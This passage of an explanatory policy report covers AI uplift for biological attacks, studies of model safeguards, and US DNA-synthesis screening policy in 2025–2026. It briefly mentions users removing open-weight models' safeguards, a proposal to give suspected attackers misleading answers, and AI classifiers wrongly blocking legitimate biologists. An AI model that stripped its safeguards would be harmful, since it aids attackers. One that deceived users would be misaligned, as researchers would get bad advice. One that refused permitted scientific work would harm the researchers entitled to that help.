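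Zhang and colleagues were much less confident in safeguards, concluding that they "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. They found that 89.6 per cent of participants with LLMs gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. The conclusion goes beyond this evidence. Many of the questions were about ordinary laboratory science, which a well-made safeguard should let through, although one test concerned pathogens with potential use as weapons. Only 11 per cent of participants used Claude Opus 4, the model with Anthropic's stricter protection. The study is better evidence that the ordinary safeguards of early 2025 did little to keep novices from specialised biological knowledge.

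Open-weight models met the condition in the written forecast almost by definition, because users can remove their safeguards. Two of the developers with no human trial in the Future of Life Institute's table, DeepSeek and Meta, published the weights of their main models. Hong's trial did not cover these models either, because participants could use only models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Open-weight models were less capable than the best closed ones in 2025, but they only have to match the closed models of mid-2025 to offer the kind of help that Zhang and colleagues measured.

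Anthropic's stricter standard also includes measures to prevent theft of Claude Opus 4's weights, but according to TIME the company still considered itself vulnerable to state-backed attackers.

### The cost to legitimate research

Scientists who develop vaccines or study outbreaks ask many of the same questions as someone planning an attack, so any filter will sometimes block legitimate researchers. Anthropic called such mistakes inevitable but expected them to affect only a narrow range of use, and it planned to adjust its classifiers in response to user complaints. The mistakes are most likely to hurt the people who could benefit most from the models, who according to OpenAI's seven experts include graduate students and researchers moving into biology from other fields.

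Both companies responded by giving some users fewer restrictions. Anthropic exempts organisations from certain blocks if it already has a relationship with them and has checked that they are legitimate, are reasonably secure and have followed its rules. It keeps monitoring them and can restore the blocks. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* lists "trusted access" for qualified researchers as the first of five parts of the company's plan. These arrangements suit a large institute better than a student or a small laboratory with no track record, and they leave the companies to decide who counts as a legitimate scientist.

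Zhang and colleagues thought that plausible but misleading answers might often deter attackers better than refusals, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. But a scientist whom the filter had misjudged would then receive wrong laboratory advice without knowing it. That could waste months, compared with the few minutes lost to a refusal, and would give researchers good reason to distrust all the model's other answers about biology.

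### The forecast part by part

Amodei was largely right about knowledge, and he was right about the timing. By mid-2025 models could give people with no training much of the specialised knowledge that he had said was missing in 2023. His claim that models might fill in everything missing was too strong for the models of 2025, since every plan in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 still had a critical failure. In 2026 even trained biologists using a much better model did not produce a fully viable plan.

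The claim that many more people could then carry out attacks remains unproven. The laboratory trial's best estimate is that a mid-2025 model made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a task, which would not add many capable attackers. The data are also consistent with a novice being 2.5 times as likely to succeed, which might. The trial also weakens Amodei's premise that nobody can get the necessary expertise from Google or a textbook. A few beginners did the core tasks using only the internet, though the tasks were simplified and the laboratory was already set up for them.

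Amodei's "some chance of 2024" did not come true, as far as the studies can show. His forecast for 2025 and 2026 is harder to judge, because Hong's trial began a month before the forecast period and ended a month into it. The models available by July 2026 were much stronger, and the written trials suggest that they give more uplift. A laboratory trial with those models could still show that Amodei was right about 2026.

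Amodei's accuracy also depends on which of his statements is judged. His prepared remarks spoke of a "substantial risk", and a risk can be real without the event happening. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI could not rule out the danger for their own models, which reasonably supports that wording. When he told Blumenthal that the risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", he claimed more than anyone has since shown. A few years without an attack would still be weak evidence against him, because biological attacks are rare. Mouton and colleagues counted only 36 among more than 200,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and at least half of the 36 killed nobody.

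## Biosecurity policy after the order was revoked, 2025–2026

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Over the next two years his administration dropped the order's attempt to oversee AI models but kept trying to control synthetic DNA, and eventually wrote stricter rules for it than Biden's. Congress again considered a DNA screening law but had not passed one by early December 2026, although the heads of the best-known AI companies had asked for it.

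### What lapsed and what survived

Developers' duty to report to the government on powerful models, including what their red teams found about biological weapons, lapsed immediately because only the order had imposed it. The Commerce Department never issued the rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Three days after the revocation, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his aim of American dominance in AI.

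Voluntary measures fared better. NIST's testing guidance stayed available. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, kept biosecurity among the risks it was to examine. The government could therefore still test models for dangerous biological abilities, but only if the companies agreed.

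OSTP's framework for screening DNA orders also stayed in place after the executive order that had called for it was revoked. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) justified screening as a way to limit the misuse of "AI-enabled biotechnologies". The framework's condition on research grants was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May, Trump told his officials to rewrite the framework.

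### Executive Order 14292 and the AI Action Plan

Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research, on 5 May 2025. It mainly concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it more dangerous. People had argued about that research since long before ChatGPT. The order focused on professional laboratories rather than amateurs using chatbots, and the 2023 testimony had no visible influence on it.

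Trump's May 2025 order gave OSTP 90 days, until 3 August, to revise or replace the 2024 framework for DNA screening. AEI's opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, also carried by the Washington Examiner, welcomed the order's instruction to add enforcement, which the framework had lacked. Trump also asked for a strategy on research without federal funding that would include DNA screening, and for a proposal to Congress if existing law was too weak to carry out the strategy. So the administration had recognised by then that a condition on grants could not cover everyone.

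In the meantime, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a web page run by ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office, carried a notice that agencies would revise or replace the framework and that the page would change when a new one was available. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, concluded that the order had revoked the earlier requirements and left it unclear what would follow. The order fits their description of American screening policy since the early 2000s as a series of reactive steps by government and private bodies.

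The White House connected DNA screening with AI again in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. The plan's short biosecurity section acknowledges that AI could give malicious actors new ways to make harmful pathogens. Its proposals are mostly about DNA. It recommends that every institution with federal research funding be required to use suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers, and that the government enforce this instead of relying on suppliers' attestations. It also recommends that OSTP help suppliers share information about suspicious customers. The plan calls for CAISI and the security agencies to build and maintain tests of AI models for national security risks, but it sets no results that a model must achieve.

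In the same plan, the White House encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models. Screening DNA orders was consistent with this, because it works the same way whichever model the customer has used.

The plan treats AI-assisted biological attacks as a real danger but does not mention Amodei. David Sacks, one of the three officials who signed its introduction, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering three months later, so the biosecurity section is unlikely to have been a favour to the company. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had urged the administration to attach screening to research funding, is a more plausible outside influence.

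### Fifteen months of delay

OSTP missed its August 2025 deadline, and a replacement framework did not appear until November 2026. Staff shortages probably contributed to the delay. Gerald Parker, who led biosecurity work at the National Security Council, resigned in July 2025. The White House office for pandemic preparedness, which Congress had created in 2022, had also lost its staff. Reports in August 2026 described a partial rebuilding.

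ARI, the advocacy group that had criticised self-attestation, warned in July 2025 of "policy whiplash" between administrations. It argued that suppliers would not invest in screening if each president could rewrite the rules. It wanted Congress to put the funding condition into law, along with a procedure for updating it. The delay supported this argument, since suppliers that had prepared for April 2025 had to wait until late 2026 to learn what the government would require instead.

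In October 2025, during the delay, Microsoft researchers published a paper in Science reporting that the screening software DNA sellers use had missed some AI-altered versions of dangerous proteins. They had worked privately with the software's makers for months before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The flaw showed why self-attestation was inadequate, since a seller using the software before the update could have attested in good faith that its screening was sound. The finding supports Matheny's 2023 warning about AI as a designer more than Amodei's about amateurs.

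The Microsoft researchers' approach to publication is also relevant to the argument over what Amodei withheld. They published their method and overall results but gave the sensitive data to an independent body, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which vets anyone who asks for it. This let other specialists check the work without Microsoft deciding who saw the data. Anthropic had no comparable arrangement for its biological study in July 2023.

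Congress returned to the subject in December 2025 with a House hearing on AI and biosecurity, which led to no binding requirement. In July 2026 the White House issued another policy that Executive Order 14292 had called for, covering high-risk laboratory research in the life sciences. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quoted Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, on the policy's three principles: some research is too risky to pursue, risks must be assessed and monitored across all biomedical research, and researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for how they do this. Nextgov also noted that the administration was promoting AI as a tool for scientific discovery through its Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025.

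### How the 2026 screening policy works

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). Two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) wrote the fullest account of it, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* NTI had supported legislation on AI and biosecurity since 2023.

Under the policy, anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers, only from "Adherent Suppliers". HHS and the Department of Agriculture will keep a public list of these suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from CITI Program, a company that trains researchers in such rules. Laboratory managers will be able to check the list instead of relying on a supplier's own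 statement.

To get on the list, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener that NIST has verified. Under the 2024 framework, sellers chose their own screening software and judged whether it was adequate. Under NSTM-6, NIST sets the standards for screeners, maintains the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and red-teams screeners and suppliers. According to CITI Program, providers, manufacturers and outside vendors can satisfy the requirements individually or jointly, so a small seller may not need to do everything itself.

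The supplier must also verify who the customer is. The screener reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it cannot resolve. Direct reporting matters because the screener has less at stake in the sale than the supplier, which has a commercial reason to give a good customer the benefit of the doubt. NIST will standardise the procedures and the deadlines for reports. Suppliers must keep the records for at least eight years so that investigators can use them if they discover a problem well after the sale.

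NSTM-6 requires benchtop synthesizers to reject any job that a verified screener has not authorised. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST must approve.

The penalties fall mainly on people and institutions that take federal money. The policy makes compliance relevant to payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Under that law, someone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, and a private whistleblower can bring the case. Violators of NSTM-6 can also lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for federal funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to monitor their own purchasing.

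The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, which puts full force in October 2027.

### The old framework and the new policy

NSTM-6 replaces the 2024 framework. Once fully in force, it will also replace the relevant parts of the October 2023 HHS guidance.

| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Holders of federal life-science funding | The same, including subrecipients |
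| How a supplier qualifies | Attests to its own compliance | Meets federal requirements and appears on a public list |
| Who checks the sequence | The seller, with software of its choice | A screener that NIST has verified |
| Length | Every stretch of 200 nucleotides, then of 50 from October 2026 | Every order of 50 or more nucleotides |
| Suspicious orders | Seller reports to the FBI or the Commerce Department | Screener reports flagged orders; supplier reports unresolved concerns |
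| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Checks built in by October 2026 | Machine refuses any job that a screener has not authorised |
| Outside testing | Principles for stress tests | NIST red-teams screeners and suppliers |
| Enforcement | Relied mainly on attestation | Loss of funding, ineligibility for up to five years, False Claims Act |
| Private customers of a participating seller | Seller had to screen them too | No requirement, according to NTI |
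| Full effect | October 2026, with the main condition due in April 2025 | October 2027 |

Most of the changes make it harder to comply just by signing a statement. Under the guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, sellers were to apply NIST's standards "where available", which left them to use their own judgement where none existed. NSTM-6 requires NIST to write the standard first and then test against it.

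The length requirement changed less than it appears to have. The 2024 framework was already due to move to stretches of 50 nucleotides in October 2026. NSTM-6 reaches about the same figure a year later, but with someone checking the result.

The new policy may weaken screening of private customers' orders. Sellers that attested to the 2024 framework had to screen all orders. NTI wrote that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen them all under NSTM-6, but that "nothing requires it". The policy says agencies should carry it out in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but does not say how.

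Neither version was in place during the period of Amodei's forecast, July 2025 to July 2026. The 2024 framework was awaiting replacement throughout, and NSTM-6 will take full effect about 15 months after that period ended. If his dates were right, the government's main barrier to an amateur planning a biological attack with a chatbot was missing when it was needed.

NTI and CITI Program do not connect the policy with the testimony. The policy formally came from Executive Order 14292, which was about risky research, though worry about AI was clearly part of the context. Wang Fang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, summarised Science's report on the policy for Chinese readers and introduced it with the growing fear that AI will make dangerous pathogens easier to create. That fear was common by 2026, so mentioning it is not evidence that officials were acting on Amodei's testimony from three years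 earlier.

### What the experts criticised

The scientists whom Science interviewed generally approved of the policy. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt, who had bought the DNA for the White House briefing in 2023, was glad the government had begun to act and thought the policy would make misuse harder, but he found some of its key wording vague.

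Esvelt's more serious complaint was that the policy covers only researchers with federal funding. CSET had identified the same gap in the 2024 framework, and it is still the most important one for the attackers Amodei described. Esvelt hoped the policy would lead companies to screen all their customers, which would make it harder for a skilled person working alone to obtain dangerous sequences.

How far the policy reaches such people depends on the sellers. A company that has already paid for verified screening may find it simpler to screen every order the same way. A company with only private customers gains nothing by paying for screening and can charge less without it. NTI pointed out that the White House acknowledges in the policy's preamble that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. A condition on grants can reduce this disadvantage by giving responsible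 firms the federally funded market, but it cannot eliminate it.

Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security raised the problem of benchtop synthesizers that laboratories already own. The rules apply to new machines, and the government only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the old ones back. This will matter less as laboratories replace their equipment, but nobody can make them do so by October 2027. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote that, as far as they could tell, nobody worked full time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

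Gronvall also objected that the policy stops at the US border and does nothing about ways of creating a dangerous pathogen that do not begin with made-to-order DNA. The first objection is serious because, by Inglesby's figures, most of the gene synthesis market was outside North America. Hopkins is more hopeful, arguing that foreign companies may adopt American screening requirements without a treaty to keep access to the American market. She also points to parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. The market incentive should work for large exporters, but it gives a foreign company with no American customers no reason to change.

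The scheme also depends on NIST, which has to write standards, verify screeners, maintain the list and algorithm, and run the red-team tests. Endy told Science that NIST had a great deal to do in very little time and that its funding was uncertain. NSTM-6 makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". NIST was already running a programme on the subject, described in its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. But if the funding does not come, researchers could face penalties for not using verified suppliers before enough suppliers have been verified, or the White House could have to postpone the deadlines again.

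A separate House bill, H.R. 3029, would set up a consortium on screening standards and authorise $5 million for NIST in each fiscal year from 2026 to 2030, or $25 million in all, according to the text on Congress.wiki. The money would come out of funds already authorised for NIST's laboratories, and Congress would still have to appropriate it.

Esvelt expected the policy to create a huge amount of work for biosafety officers, who oversee laboratory safety at research institutions and would have to check purchases. None of these criticisms is an argument for keeping the 2024 framework. Monrad and colleagues, who had long wanted a new policy, called it "a big step" that left some challenges open. Screening still falls short of their targets for 2030, which are for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 per cent to identify worrying sequences in realistic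 tests. Gronvall also wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against both natural and deliberate pandemics.

### The letter of June 2026

Five months before the policy appeared, an open letter asked Congress to make DNA screening and recordkeeping mandatory, which a president cannot do. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), in the trade publication Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, reported that the letter came out on 3 June. Its signatories included researchers, national security experts and former White House officials. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a statement from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed.

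The chief executives of four AI developers also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. Amodei, who gave the 2023 warning, is the closest link between it and any proposal of 2025–2026, but his request had changed. In July 2023 he asked for rules on AI models and the hardware behind them, while this time he asked Congress to regulate the companies that sell DNA.

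The four companies jointly asked for controls on the DNA supply. He personally still wanted mandatory tests of models as well.

The change makes sense because screening does not require anyone to settle how much uplift a model gives, and because a physical checkpoint had become more valuable now that models could supply much of the written knowledge. Wormuth, the president of NTI, gave the second reason for signing. She wrote that AI now outperforms many virologists with doctorates on questions about technical laboratory skills, and that together with DNA synthesis it can "meaningfully lower the barrier to misuse". Her argument is close to the one Amodei made in 2023, but she cites test results where he extrapolated. The 2025 laboratory trial is a reason for caution about how well such scores predict practical ability.

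A sceptic would point out that the AI companies were asking for rules that would cost them almost nothing. Their products had made the danger more urgent, but others would have to do the checking. A law on DNA orders could also make a law on AI models seem less necessary, whether or not anyone intended it.

The DNA makers' support weakens this objection but raises another. NTI reported that major American synthesis companies had endorsed legislation for the entire US market. Those that already screen would gain if their cheaper rivals had to do the same, and Hopkins lists regulatory capture among the risks of screening policy. This gain seems fairly harmless, since a company that pays for a safeguard can fairly object to competitors that leave it out, provided the cost of verification doesn't shut out small firms willing to comply.

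### Bills in the 2025–2026 Congress

By August 2026, proposals filled 15 pages of an appendix in *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from a Harvard project led by Biden's former homeland security adviser. Two of the proposals would make screening compulsory across the market.

The Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), was introduced by Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, with Amy Klobuchar. According to the opinion article that AEI published, it would require screening by every provider that sells to US customers, set up a system of audits and adversarial testing, and order a review of all the government's biosecurity powers. Klobuchar was one of the five senators at the July 2023 hearing where Amodei made his forecast, but she does not appear to have named the testimony as a reason for the bill.

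PolicySoup's legislative tracking page *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records that members of both parties introduced the House bill later, on 31 August 2026, and that it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, as the House versions of the July 2023 bills had. Its official title refers to DNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". Congress would use its power over commerce to reach private buyers, because that power lets it regulate a sale between two private parties, while a grant condition only lets the government withdraw its own money.

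NTI thought each bill had strengths and wanted the sponsors to combine them. Under NTI's version, every provider, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines would have to screen, whether or not the buyer had federal funds. The Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test the screeners. A law would be harder to undo than NSTM-6, which a future president can revise, just as Trump replaced Biden's framework.

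AI companies kept pressing for legislation, and OpenAI added its own endorsements in September 2026. Neither bill had become law by early December, and NTI was already aiming for the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

The defence legislation that Trump signed in December 2025 required the Director of National Intelligence to write a policy within 90 days of 18 December 2025. The policy was to keep intelligence agencies that buy products made with synthetic DNA or RNA from contracting with certain Chinese biotechnology suppliers (Counsel Stack, *50 U.S.C. § 3334e–1*). The provision does not require sellers to screen their customers, and it has no apparent connection with AI or the testimony.

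### State laws and the White House accord

States did more than Congress to put duties on AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Under the law, these risks include a model providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon, if this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. That is close to Amodei's description of a model that supplies missing expertise. Anthropic endorsed the bill. The bill's drafters drew on a report by experts Newsom had convened, and there is no sign that they relied on the testimony.

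New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. California's law requires developers to describe their tests and report serious incidents, but like Biden's reporting requirement, it doesn't set a test that a model must pass. Unlike Biden's requirement, it mandates some public disclosure.

In California, Assembly Bill 1864 would impose screening requirements like those of the federal bill on DNA sales within the state. An opinion article in The Scientist, *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, praised the bill but argued that mandatory screening was only half of the answer, because screening technology also has to improve as AI makes it easier to redesign sequences. A state can't do much to improve the technology on its own, which is a reason to want NIST's standards even where state law requires screening.

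At the federal level, AI companies went back to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Outside auditors could supply the check that the White House commitments of July 2023 lacked. But the tasks Reuters described are general, and there is no separate deadline for biological weapons, which headed the list of dangers in 2023.
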